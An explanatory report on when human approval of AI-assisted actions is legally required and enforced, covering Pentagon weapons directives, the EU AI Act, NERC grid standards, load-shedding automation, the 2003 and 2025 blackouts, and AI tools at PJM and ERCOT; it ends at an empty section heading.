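# Human authorisation of AI-assisted decisions in energy, defence, trade and critical infrastructure

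## What is a human authorisation requirement, and when is it enforced?

A human authorisation requirement is a rule that forbids an action until a person in a named role has approved it. Electricity grids, nuclear reactors, armed forces and export-control offices had such rules long before they used AI tools, because the actions they govern are dangerous, costly or hard to undo. The people who wrote those rules could usually assume that the approver or a colleague had worked out that the action was needed. Software now does a growing share of that work. It forecasts how much power a city will use, marks a vehicle in drone footage as a possible target, or flags one shipment among thousands, and the approver starts from its output.

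Whether an old rule still works depends on what it requires a person to do and on whether failing to do it has consequences.

### Four duties that sound alike

A phrase like "a human remains responsible" can refer to four different duties. Someone may have to approve an action before it happens. Someone may have to supervise a machine, with the power to stop or reverse what it does (an override). Someone may need a qualification, such as a licence or certificate, before operating the controls. And someone may have to answer for the result afterwards, to a superior, a regulator or a court. Only the duty to approve beforehand is an authorisation requirement, and the other three often exist without it.

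*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's internal directive on autonomy in weapons, contains all four. Three senior officials, including the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops use them. Designers must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions off. The Department also requires the armed services to certify that operators have had the right training, and its personnel remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. The senior officials approve a type of weapon, not each shot, so the rule is much less strict than the phrase "senior officials must approve autonomous weapons" may suggest.

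In practice, a system can also meet some of these duties without meeting the others. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), a former official whose office rewrote the directive, describes a future air-to-air missile for use where pilots have no reliable communications. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its image-recognition software then finds the target. A person has approved the launch and a person will answer for it, but there is no override because nobody can call the missile back.

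By contrast, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires that people be able to override a "high-risk" system, but generally not that they approve its output before anyone acts on it. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where no one may act on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

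A newer American rule separates accountability for AI-generated code from the duty to approve it. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 makes developers fully accountable for all the code they generate with AI. That code goes through much the same review and testing as code people write by hand, but the instruction also expressly requires human review and approval where AI has changed functions critical to security or safety.

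### When a rule is enforced

A rule counts as enforced when it binds a named party, someone with access to the evidence checks whether that party complies, and a breach carries a penalty. Many rules meet only one or two of these conditions. For example, a company's published promise to keep people in charge of its AI names a party, but it is not enforced if no outsider can see the logs and the company faces no penalty for breaking it.

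Much depends on where a rule comes from. The usual sources run roughly from the hardest to escape to the easiest:

| Source | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Anyone within its terms | Fines, loss of a licence, sometimes prosecution |
| Regulation | An agency, using powers from a statute | The firms and people the agency regulates | Civil penalties, suspension of a licence |
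| Mandatory technical standard | An expert or industry body, with a regulator's approval | The companies the standard covers | Penalties under the regulator's authority |
| Internal directive | The head of an organisation | Its own units and staff | Discipline, or a waiver |
| Contract | The parties | The parties | Damages, loss of the contract |
| Voluntary guidance | Anyone | Nobody | Nothing directly |

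(An EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is itself legislation, and belongs in the top row.)

Technical standards are probably the least familiar of these to an outsider, but they matter a great deal for the power grid. Engineers draft them, and the regulator's approval gives them legal force. In an order published in the Federal Register (2015), the American energy regulator approved standards submitted by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which it had accepted as the grid's standard-setter. One dealt with emergency operations and another with undervoltage load shedding, which means cutting off some customers when the voltage sags so that the rest of the system keeps running.

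An internal directive can be worded as strictly as a statute, but the organisation that issued it can also lift it, whereas an administration needs Congress to undo a statute. Any of the four officials who share the Pentagon's weapon reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them when there is urgent military need. Horowitz noted in 2025 that the administration could revise or replace the whole directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported in July 2026 that a White House memorandum had since told the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days.

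Contracts rank low in the table because they bind only the parties that sign them, but they can still be useful. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's software instruction lets developers of proprietary software use only AI services whose suppliers agree by contract to let designated authorities audit and monitor the use. This gives the department access to evidence that a supplier might otherwise withhold. A contract with a real audit clause and a credible threat of cancellation may control one supplier better than a statute with no inspections. The ranking is a guide to how much force a rule can have, so the three tests are still needed to show how much force it has in practice.

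### In the loop, on the loop, or settled in advance

AI enters a decision in one of three ways. First, it can inform a person, who then acts. Software that forecasts, ranks or recommends in this way is a decision-support tool, and a human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until a person approves. Second, the AI can act unless a supervising person stops it, which puts the human "on the loop". Third, it can act alone within settings that people approved beforehand, which is called pre-authorised automation.

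Writers use phrases such as "human in the loop" to mean different things. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gathers examples from scholars and technology companies. One is an IBM page that recommends human-in-the-loop methods as a way to make a person accountable for what an AI system does, which confuses approving an action with being accountable for it. It can also be unclear where the loop begins and ends. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of a radar-guided missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and steers itself to the target. The text treats the pilot as in the loop if the term refers to the decision to launch, but not if it refers to the missile's guidance.

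A system's hardware does not show whether a human must authorise its decisions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which places the operator "in the loop". The same hardware would support either arrangement, and operating policy can switch between them.

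Official statements have to be read with this in mind. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised American targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe current practice, but as Horowitz points out, the weapons directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its drafters deliberately left out "human in the loop". He would stop using "loop" terms for these weapons because they suggest continuous supervision, which even conventional weapons do not get.

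Pre-authorised automation moves the human decision to an earlier point. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* distinguishes control over the policy rules that a weapon mechanically follows from control over the firing itself. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the sailor can switch it to an automatic mode, in which it engages them faster than any human could. People decide that the gun may defend the ship and when it may do so automatically, but no one approves the individual shots.

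### Disconnecting 200 megawatts

To see the contrast in a civilian case, suppose a large power station fails on a hot afternoon, neighbouring regions have no power to spare, and the grid will soon be 200 megawatts short, roughly the average use of 150,000 American homes. Unless a person or an automated system disconnects that much demand, the shortage could spread and cut power to a much larger area.

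In the first arrangement, an AI tool forecasts the shortfall and proposes which feeders to cut, leaving out those that supply hospitals. Feeders are local lines that each serve anywhere from a few streets to a few thousand customers. The list goes to the system operator, the certified person in the control room who runs the high-voltage grid in real time. The operator can accept the list, change it, or first call a neighbouring control room to ask for spare power. No feeder is cut until the operator gives the order. The operator decides minutes before the lights go out, and the log records a name, a time and an instruction. It doesn't show what information the operator had unless the company also saved the forecast, the recommended list and the version of the software that produced them.

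Now suppose the software announces that it will open the breakers, the switches that cut off each feeder, in sixty seconds unless the operator cancels. The only record afterwards is a time-stamped machine log showing no cancellation, and it looks the same whether the operator studied the list of feeders and agreed with it or was on the phone. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* gives two reasons to expect that operators will fairly often let an action proceed without reviewing it: people who watch a largely autonomous system get bored and distracted, and many such systems move too fast for anyone to challenge them. Sixty seconds is longer than some machines allow, but it is short for a person who must also deal with a failed power station.

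The third arrangement needs nobody in the control room. Relays measure the voltage on a line and trip the breakers when it stays below a set level for a set number of seconds. Engineers chose the level, the delay and the feeders months earlier, and managers approved them. The record therefore consists of a signed study that explains the settings and an event log from the day. If the relays cut off the wrong district, an investigator would start with the study. That is reasonable for a fixed relay, because an engineer can work out from the settings what it will do. The study would be much less informative if the relay used a trained AI model whose response to unusual conditions nobody had been able to list in advance.

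Three different rules fit the description "human control of load shedding". A rule that the system operator must approve any disconnection of customers beforehand would permit only the first arrangement. A rule that the operator must be able to intervene would also permit the second, and a rule that requires only that the settings be approved would allow the third.

### Full compliance, and the machine's choice

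Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The AI Act describes it as relying automatically or too heavily on a system's output, and mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions made by people.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider the influence of automation bias potentially significant where the law assumes a human decision but a machine in fact supplies the direction. The operator with the list of feeders is in that position. At twenty to six, the screen shows fourteen feeders in order, with no second list and no time to rebuild the forecast by hand, and the operator approves after eight seconds. Although the software has settled how much to cut, where and when, the authorisation requirement passes all three tests of enforcement if the rule binds the operator by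 name, an auditor can find the approval in the log, and the company would have faced a fine had the approval been missing.

The EU has responded by writing this danger into law. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that builds it, must enable its overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier find two weaknesses in this duty. It falls on the provider, although the bias arises inside the organisation that uses the system and depends partly on conditions there. A breach is also hard to prove, because for many decisions no one can establish what an unbiased person would have chosen. So although the duty is at the top of the ranking, compliance with it is hard to check. They also cite a European Parliament opinion, which warned that keeping a human in the loop can give an AI system more than the supporting role its designers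 intended, and can deprive people of the experience they would need to judge it. The Act's final recitals omit that warning.

An auditor could count how often operators reject the software's recommendations, but a rate near zero could mean either that operators approve them without checking or that operators are attentive and the software is very good.

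## Who must authorise actions on the power grid, and what already happens without a human?

In most of the United States and Canada, the system operator with the list of fourteen feeders would work under standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, or NERC. The standards regulate who may operate the controls, how control rooms pass orders to each other and who must obey them. Very few require anyone to approve an action before it happens. Some of the most drastic actions, including cutting off power to whole districts, happen automatically, before a person could read the alarm.

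### Who runs the grid, and who can fine them

Three kinds of organisation share real-time control of the grid. A reliability coordinator monitors a wide region and has final authority when a problem crosses company boundaries. A balancing authority keeps generation equal to demand in its area, allowing for power that flows in and out. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines and substations. One organisation can hold several roles. PJM, which serves all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, holds all three.

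NERC's standards were voluntary until June 2007, when the first set became binding. Congress made this possible in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, in response to the August 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people. The section (U.S. Code, *Title 16—Conservation*) requires every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system to comply with the standards in force. The *Reliability Primer* (2020) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator, describes that system as the interconnected electric grid. NERC is a private body, and its standards get their legal force from FERC's approval. FERC can also send a standard back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but the statute doesn't let FERC substitute its own text.

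NERC can fine a company after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The fine takes effect no earlier than the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC. FERC can confirm, change or cancel the fine. It can also bring its own case, even against a company that is only about to break a standard. NERC can delegate enforcement of the standards to regional bodies.

In January 2025 FERC raised the maximum civil penalty under the Federal Power Act from $1,544,521 to $1,584,648 per violation, per day. Agencies normally adjust these penalties for inflation each year, but a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data. The White House budget office (OMB) therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts in its memorandum *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. At that rate, a 30-day violation could in theory cost a company about $47.5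 million. Actual fines must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and take into account the company's efforts to fix it.

These rules meet the previous section's tests for enforcement, but their reach is limited. Section 215 does not apply in Alaska or Hawaii, and its definition of the bulk-power system excludes local distribution, the wires that run down residential streets. Canadian provinces adopt the standards on their own timetables. Alberta's version of the main operating standard, AESO's *Transmission Operations*, does not take effect until January 2028.

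### The certified operator

NERC's standard PER-003-2, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to staff their real-time positions with certified system operators. A reliability coordinator's staff must show minimum competence in eight areas, including emergency operations, voltage, and the relays that protect equipment. A transmission operator's staff must show it in five of these areas, and a balancing authority's staff in four. Failing to fill a position with a certified operator counts as a severe breach, and the standard has no category for a minor one.

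A footnote permits people without a certificate to perform reliability-related tasks, but only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at the same position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for how those tasks are performed. It does not require the certified operator to approve each step, so a trainee who opens a breaker under this supervision has complied even if nobody approved the action beforehand.

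The footnote came out of a dispute about trainees. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments on Operating Personnel Credentials Standard*, a July 2010 response to comments from over 65 companies, the drafters said that no trainee should be left in control of the grid. Their footnote covered people "learning or observing" an operator's tasks, while the broader wording now in force covers people "performing any reliability-related task". Some companies also wanted permission to use uncertified staff while moving from a main control centre to a backup in an emergency. The drafters refused because companies might use a written exception when conditions did not justify it. They expected auditors to take an emergency into account and to seek a penalty only where the facts warranted one.

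Manitoba Hydro objected that a certificate does not guarantee competence. The drafters agreed and said that companies address other aspects of competence under the separate training standard. According to the drafters, the exam for reliability coordinators then had 35 questions on emergencies: 7 tested recall, 21 the application of knowledge and 7 analysis. Such an exam can show that an operator knows what to do in an emergency, but not whether the operator will question a plausible recommendation when busy.

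The footnote refers to "personnel", so it gives no clear answer where software performs the task. NERC has since published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but it is not binding. NERC's training standard, *Operations Personnel Training*, comes a little closer to an answer. It requires each company to list its own real-time reliability tasks, review the list every year and verify that each operator can perform the tasks assigned to them. When a company adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify its operators again. This duty would apply if a company counted reviewing an AI tool's proposals as a new task, but that decision is left to the company.

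The same standard also covers dispatchers at a power company's central office who may work out specific instructions for the plants under their control, but exempts those who relay instructions "without making any modifications". This exemption makes sense when another trained person has worked out the instruction, but less so if the instruction comes from software and the person relaying it is the only one who reads it.

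### A command must be given, repeated and obeyed

NERC defines an Operating Instruction as a command by the operating personnel responsible for real-time operation to change or preserve the state of some part of the grid. *Communications*, part of the switching rules of Snohomish PUD, a public utility in Washington State, reproduces this definition, which excludes discussion of "potential options or alternatives". So when software proposes disconnecting fourteen feeders, nobody has yet issued an Operating Instruction. The system operator issues one by phoning the local utility and telling it to open the breakers.

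The rules for instructions given by phone are in NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (2017), numbered COM-002-4. FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards*, an order from April 2015, approved these rules. The person who receives a spoken instruction must repeat it, though not necessarily word for word, or ask to hear it again. The person who gave it must then confirm that the repetition was correct or give the instruction again. Operators must be trained on this procedure before they issue any instructions. Skipping the repetition in an emergency is a moderate violation, or a severe one if it results in a cascading failure. Repeating an instruction catches a misheard line number, but not an instruction that was wrong from the start.

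Recipients of an instruction have little room to refuse it. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires balancing authorities, power plants and local utilities to comply with a transmission operator's instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017) gives the reliability coordinator the same power over all of them and over the transmission operator. The duty once covered only a narrower class of "reliability directives". FERC had argued that directives should bind at all times, not just in emergencies, and its *Order No. 817* (2015) approved the revised standards.

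A plant operator who merely thinks an instruction is a mistake can query it, but these standards give them no grounds to refuse it. The system was built on the assumption that control room staff can see more than plant staff, which is usually right. But if a system operator accepts a bad forecast and issues a command based on it, everyone downstream must obey.

The central requirement of the two standards is that the transmission operator and the reliability coordinator act to keep the grid reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Neither standard makes the system operator's consent a condition of acting, and an operator who waits too long is more likely to break the rule than one who acts quickly. NERC's text also accepts automatic action as a way of complying. A company must start its operating plan when a line exceeds its limits, and its evidence of having done so can include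 the settings of "automatically switched equipment".

The wording comes closest to requiring human authorisation where it covers planned outages and maintenance of the equipment that system operators use to see and control the grid, such as telemetry and monitoring tools. Transmission operators and balancing authorities must give their system operators the authority to approve both. A technician who wants to take a monitoring server down for an update should expect to need approval from the control room.

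### Turning off customers

Load shedding can be manual or automatic, although it is where one might most expect a strict rule about approval. *When manual load shedding is necessary*, by the grid managers Pursley, Brown and Stephens, describes it as a last resort, used to protect the wider system and prevent a large cascading outage. NERC's *Emergency Operations* (EOP-011-4, 2026) requires each balancing authority to keep a dated emergency plan that its reliability coordinator has reviewed. The plan must provide for transmission operators to cut demand by "operator-controlled manual" shedding or by relays that respond to low voltage or low frequency. It must also exclude gas facilities that the grid depends on from schemes that pay customers to use less electricity in extreme cold. Otherwise a utility could cut power to a pipeline compressor and lose the gas-fired power station it supplies.

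Manual load shedding works when operators have minutes to act. The standard that preceded this one, NERC's *Load Shedding Plans* (2010), required companies to be able to shed load fast enough to deal with the emergency. Texas relied on manual shedding in February 2021, when frozen power plants failed across the state. Control-room staff ordered utilities to disconnect customers in stages, up to about 20,000 MW of load, and kept the grid from collapsing. Frequency stayed dangerously low for more than four minutes, which was long enough for staff to give several orders.

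The emergency standard still allows an operator to give the order or a relay to follow approved settings, which are two of the three arrangements in the 200-megawatt example. The second arrangement, where software opens the breakers after sixty seconds unless the operator cancels, does not fit either description neatly. The standards on credentials, communications and transmission operations do not expressly forbid it, provided that a certified operator is at the desk.

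### What an auditor asks for

Each standard lists the evidence a company should be able to produce:

| Standard | What it requires | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PER-003-2 | Certified operators in real-time positions | Lists of positions and staff, certificates with expiry dates, work schedules |
| COM-002-4 | Training, and repetition of spoken instructions | Training records, voice recordings or transcripts, yearly reviews |
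| TOP-001-6 and IRO-001-4 | Acting to protect the grid, and obeying instructions | Dated operator logs, recordings, electronic messages |
| TOP-001-6 | An assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes | Computer logs with times, or dated checklists |
| EOP-011-4 | An emergency plan | The dated plan, and proof that the reliability coordinator reviewed it |

A company that refused an instruction must provide a copy of the safety rule or law that justified its refusal. In a draft audit worksheet, NERC (2020) also asks the company to name the expert responsible for each requirement.

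An auditor can use these records to establish who was on shift, what they ordered and whether the recipient repeated the order back. None of the lists includes the forecast or recommendation behind the order. A recorded phone call may contain some of the operator's reasons, but the communications standard requires companies to keep recordings for only 90 days unless an investigator asks for longer. The half-hourly assessment leaves even less evidence of human judgment. The transmission operator must "ensure" that a person or a system performs it, and a computer log showing the time is acceptable proof.

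### What runs on settings approved in advance

Much of the grid's moment-to-moment control is pre-authorised automation. Its main forms differ mostly in speed and in who settles the rules beforehand:

| Mechanism | What it does | Typical speed | Who approves the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Opens breakers around a short circuit or failing equipment | About a tenth of a second | Engineers at the company that owns the equipment |
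| Under-frequency load shedding | Disconnects blocks of customers when generation falls short | A fraction of a second | Regional planners design the scheme and utilities set the relays |
| Remedial action scheme | Carries out a planned response to a particular failure, such as tripping a generator when a line is lost | A fraction of a second to several seconds | The owner proposes it and the reliability coordinator reviews it |
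| Automatic generation control | Raises or lowers the output of power plants to keep supply and demand equal | Every few seconds | The balancing authority |
| Market dispatch | Chooses the cheapest mix of plants that keeps lines within their limits | Every five minutes | The market operator, under rules that FERC accepts |

Remedial action schemes get the most formal scrutiny. FERC's *Order No. 818* (2015), which approved an earlier version of the emergency standard, also approved NERC's revised terms for them. Under another NERC standard, PRC-012-2, a company that wants to install or change such a scheme must send the design to its reliability coordinator. If the coordinator finds a reliability problem, the company must fix it and get approval before switching the scheme on. This human authorisation requirement is enforceable by penalty and applies to the scheme's design. When the scheme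 later trips a power station, no one approves the trip, and transmission operators only have to monitor the scheme's status.

Market dispatch is the slowest of the five and the one where people could most easily approve each decision. Every five minutes, software calculates how much hundreds of plants should produce, and in most regions the results go to the plants electronically. PJM has been a partial exception, because its dispatchers have traditionally approved a solution before the signals go out. A dispatcher with a few minutes and several hundred plants cannot redo the calculation, but can check whether the demand forecast looks sensible, whether an important line is close to its limit and whether the result differs unexpectedly from the last one.

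### A shortage that lasts 1.2 seconds

A drop in frequency shows why people cannot approve the faster actions one at a time. North American generators turn in step, so that the current alternates 60 times a second, or at 60 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds supply, the generators give up some of the energy stored in their rotation and slow down. At first, the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

rate of fall (Hz per second) = (shortage ÷ generator capacity) × 60 ÷ (2 × H)

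where *H*, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the rotating machines could deliver their full rated power from stored energy alone. A value of 4 seconds is reasonable for a system made up mainly of large turbines.

Suppose a storm separates part of the American Northeast from its neighbours. The area has 20,000 MW of demand and 20,000 MW of generating capacity running, but it loses the 2,000 MW it was importing. If the generators have an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency begins to fall at 0.75 Hz per second (0.1 × 60 ÷ 8). The regional standard, PRC-006-NPCC, requires larger utilities to disconnect about 7% of demand when the frequency reaches 59.5 Hz, another 7% at 59.3 Hz, and further blocks at 59.1 and 58.9 Hz. The relay and breaker have about 0.3 seconds to disconnect each block.

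| Time after the lines fail | Frequency | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60.00 Hz | The area is 2,000 MW short |
| 0.67 seconds | 59.50 Hz | The first group of relays starts to operate |
| 0.93 seconds | 59.30 Hz | The second group starts to operate |
| 0.97 seconds | 59.28 Hz | The first 1,400 MW of demand disconnects, and the fall slows |
| 1.23 seconds | 59.22 Hz | The second 1,400 MW disconnects, and frequency begins to rise |

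This simplified calculation leaves out the generators' own speed governors, which add some power within seconds, and the small fall in demand that comes with lower frequency. Both would slow the decline a little, but not enough to give a person time to take part in the decision. Without load shedding, the frequency would reach 57.8 Hz after about three seconds, at which point generators in the eastern grid no longer have to stay connected. Any that disconnected would make the shortage worse. An operator following the communications standard would have to speak the instruction, hear it repeated and confirm it, which would take longer than those three seconds.

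With these settings, the relays in this example cut 2,800 MW of demand to cover a shortage of 2,000 MW, because the second group started before the first had finished. An operator with a minute to think would have cut less. Planners accept some unnecessary disconnections because a scheme that cuts too little, too late, can leave every customer without power. Governors and generation control then bring the frequency back towards 60 Hz, and human operators decide when it is safe to reconnect customers.

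### August 2003: authority without information

On 14 August 2003, staff at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had the time and authority to act. According to the final report of the US–Canadian task force on the blackout, the alarm software in their control room stopped working at 14:14 without the operators knowing. Computer-support staff later restarted the failed servers but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

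Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies and power plants phoned to report strange readings, but the operators' own screens showed no alarm, and for most of that time they kept treating the system as normal. The regional reliability coordinator might have warned them, but its own analysis tool had been down for much of the afternoon. At about 16:06 another major line, Sammis–Star, shut down, and within minutes the failure had spread across eight states and Ontario.

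The task force found that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy's operators could have ordered the cut but saw no reason to, so a rule requiring a certified operator's approval before cutting demand would have made no difference that day.

Several of today's requirements directly address this failure. The half-hourly assessment would have been due at least three times between 14:14 and the loss of Sammis–Star. Companies must also tell their reliability coordinator about unplanned outages of monitoring equipment that last 30 minutes or more. But someone has to notice the outage first, and alarm software that has failed silently looks much the same as alarm software with nothing to report. The assessment is the better safeguard because it requires a fresh look at the grid even when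 nothing seems wrong, although it too relies on data and software that work.

### Europe's rules and the 27 seconds of April 2025

The EU's System Operation Guideline is binding law despite its name. Like the American credentials standard, it focuses on individual operators. A national grid company may not let anyone work unsupervised in real-time operation without certification. The main difference is that the company certifies its own staff, whereas NERC runs a common certification programme for North America. National authorities enforce the guideline. A companion regulation on emergencies requires automatic load shedding. In continental Europe, where the grid runs at 50 Hz, this must begin when frequency falls to 49 Hz.

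On 28 April 2025 these arrangements did not prevent the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, reconstructed the event in a factual report and then a final report. In the half-hour before the collapse, there were two episodes in which power and voltage swung back and forth across the network. Operators changed the network's layout and reduced exports to France, which calmed the swings but also tended to raise the voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off about 355 MW of generation. Voltage rose further, and more plants shut down automatically to prevent damage. Both countries' grids had collapsed within 27 seconds of the transformer disconnecting.

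Unlike the operators in Ohio, those in Madrid knew there was trouble and had been acting on it, but they didn't have enough time once the cascade began. Equipment can lower the voltage, but to use it by hand an operator has to see the rise, choose a device and send a command, while new disconnections keep changing the problem.

Automation acted quickly but failed to prevent the blackout. Load-shedding relays operated as planned in the last few seconds because frequency was falling. But their settings were designed for a shortage of power, and this cascade had started with excessive voltage. Disconnecting demand helps frequency but tends to raise voltage. ENTSO-E's final report traced the blackout to a combination of causes, including gaps in how the Spanish system controlled voltage and how plants responded to it. Engineers, grid companies and regulators had settled most of those arrangements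 long before the operators started work that morning.

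## What changes when AI advises grid operators or acts from outside the control room?

The list of fourteen feeders has a close counterpart at PJM. In 2022 a derecho, a fast-moving line of severe thunderstorms, left part of the region with 16 transmission outages. PJM told American Electric Power, one of its utilities, to cut demand before another failure could start a cascade. PJM's tools and procedures suit emergencies in which one possible failure threatens to overload one line, but this time the control room had to consider ten possible failures and several limits at once. PJM staff later worked on a method that calculates how much demand to cut to stay within all the limits, then uses machine learning to propose alternative groups of feeders. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tests succeeded,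 but that an operator would still need to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a utility.

PJM staff reached that view in an internal discussion. NERC's standards do not regulate how an operator arrives at the list of feeders to cut. The PJM method does improve on the screen in the earlier example, because an operator who sees several groups of feeders can at least compare them.

### Which tools inform and which act

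PJM and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, have mostly described AI tools that forecast, sort or search. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two in current use. One forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, and the other detects unusual price spikes and price differences. ERCOT also hopes for software that would give operators recommendations at critical moments so they can decide faster.

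Several of PJM's experiments ended before they reached daily use. One model forecast how much power would flow between PJM and its neighbours. It did exceptionally well for some connections, but PJM had no staff assigned to maintain it and ended the project. Another model read outage tickets, which companies send to PJM about work on their equipment, and picked out those that involved switching on something new. Walter and colleagues describe the existing manual review as slow and error-prone, but PJM still left the decision to people because each company's tickets needed different preparation before the model could read them. This made the process too complex to run and could have biased the results. California's grid operator announced a pilot in 2025 of Genie, a generative AI tool from the software company OATI that reads and summarises outage reports.

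AI forecasting leaves the formal decision to someone else, so it may seem the least controversial use of AI. Dziho (2026) describes the usual sequence in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, the regional body that monitors compliance with NERC's standards in ERCOT's area. New data arrive, the model makes a prediction, an operator reviews it and someone decides. As a demonstration, Dziho trained simple models on two years of hourly ERCOT demand, without weather or holiday data. The average error was 480 MW, which is small compared with peaks of 70,000 to 85,000 MW but more than twice the shortage in the 200-megawatt example.

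Human review can disappear when another program uses the forecast. Market dispatch software, for example, schedules generation from a demand forecast. If the forecast is 480 MW too low, the software will schedule roughly 480 MW too little unless a dispatcher notices, and automatic generation control will have to make up as much of the difference as it can. The forecasting tool has then changed what power plants do, even though it only supplied a number. Whether a tool informs or acts therefore depends on where its output goes.

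Forecasts also get worse when conditions no longer match the data they were built on. PJM's weekday peak demand fell by 10.4% on average between March and May 2020, during the first pandemic restrictions. A change that abrupt is easy to see, but Walter and colleagues are more concerned about forecasts that worsen gradually, because staff may not know when to retrain a model or go back to an older system.

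Contingency screening is harder to supervise. Control-room software repeatedly simulates what would happen if a line or power plant failed, and machine learning can help pick out the dangerous cases. Dziho's other demonstration shows a weakness of any such filter. Its model sorted the connection points of a small test network into those with normal voltage and those at risk. Of 45 points in the test, 21 were at risk. The model flagged 16 of them, missed 5 and raised 2 false alarms. An operator who checked all 18 warnings could catch both false alarms, but would have no prompt to look for the 5 missed points among the 27 that the model had passed as normal. Requiring a person to approve every recommendation does not help when the software fails to give a warning. The model was a teaching example built from a single snapshot of the network, so its error rate is weak evidence about commercial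 products.

Language models have so far had a more modest role. PJM loaded its public manuals, tariff and operating agreement into Microsoft Copilot Studio and gave the resulting chatbot to pilot users. After several months, it judged that the chatbot was imperfect but could save a lot of staff time. ERCOT considers language models promising as support, with expert oversight, but sees serious limits for critical work because they were trained on little specialised power-system data, are not adapted to physical principles and give probabilistic answers. NREL, a US government energy laboratory since renamed NLR, has worked on eGridGPT, a language model for the electric grid. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) discusses such tools alongside habits that safety-critical organisations try to keep, including a reluctance to simplify and a deep understanding of current conditions. A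 fluent summary could weaken both habits if operators read it instead of the underlying data.

| Tool | Where | Status | Informs or acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | ERCOT | In use | Informs staff, but acts indirectly where dispatch software uses it |
| Forecast of battery charge and large flexible loads | ERCOT | In use | Informs |
| Detector of unusual prices | ERCOT | In use | Informs |
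| Load-shedding plans | PJM | Tested | Would inform, with operator verification |
| Outage-ticket classifier | PJM | Not put into production | Would have informed |
| Search of manuals by chatbot | PJM | Pilot | Informs |
| Inspection of power lines from drone images | Baltimore Gas and Electric | In use | Informs maintenance staff |
| Live estimates of line capacity and equipment health | Portland General Electric | Demonstration | Informs, but could act indirectly if dispatch software used the estimates |

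### NERC's advice: the operator's "final input"

In its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC recommends that the operator have "the final input". This is the closest NERC has come to asking for human authorisation of what an AI tool proposes, but FERC has not approved the recommendation as a standard, so an auditor cannot seek a fine from a company that ignores it.

The phrase would also have to be more precise to serve as a standard. The designer of the software that opens the breakers after sixty seconds unless the operator cancels could argue that the operator has the final input, since nothing can happen after a cancellation. A stricter reader would reply that an operator who did nothing gave no input. A binding rule would have to specify whether the machine must wait for a person, what that person must see first, and what record the company must keep. It would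 also need an exception for relays and other automation that must act before anyone can respond.

Neither NERC nor FERC appears to have turned the recommendation into a requirement. Dziho's March 2026 presentation repeats the general idea, describing AI as "a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators". It recommends human review of AI recommendations and advises companies to fit AI into NERC's existing framework. Neither the presentation nor the cybersecurity agencies' joint guidance on AI in operational technology is binding.

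There is little evidence on how certified operators would use their final input. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, piloted a machine-learning recommender with only one participant. A pilot that small can reveal that a display is confusing or that a suggestion comes too late to use, but it cannot show how often operators would accept a bad recommendation or whether they would do better without the tool.

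### Do the existing standards reach software?

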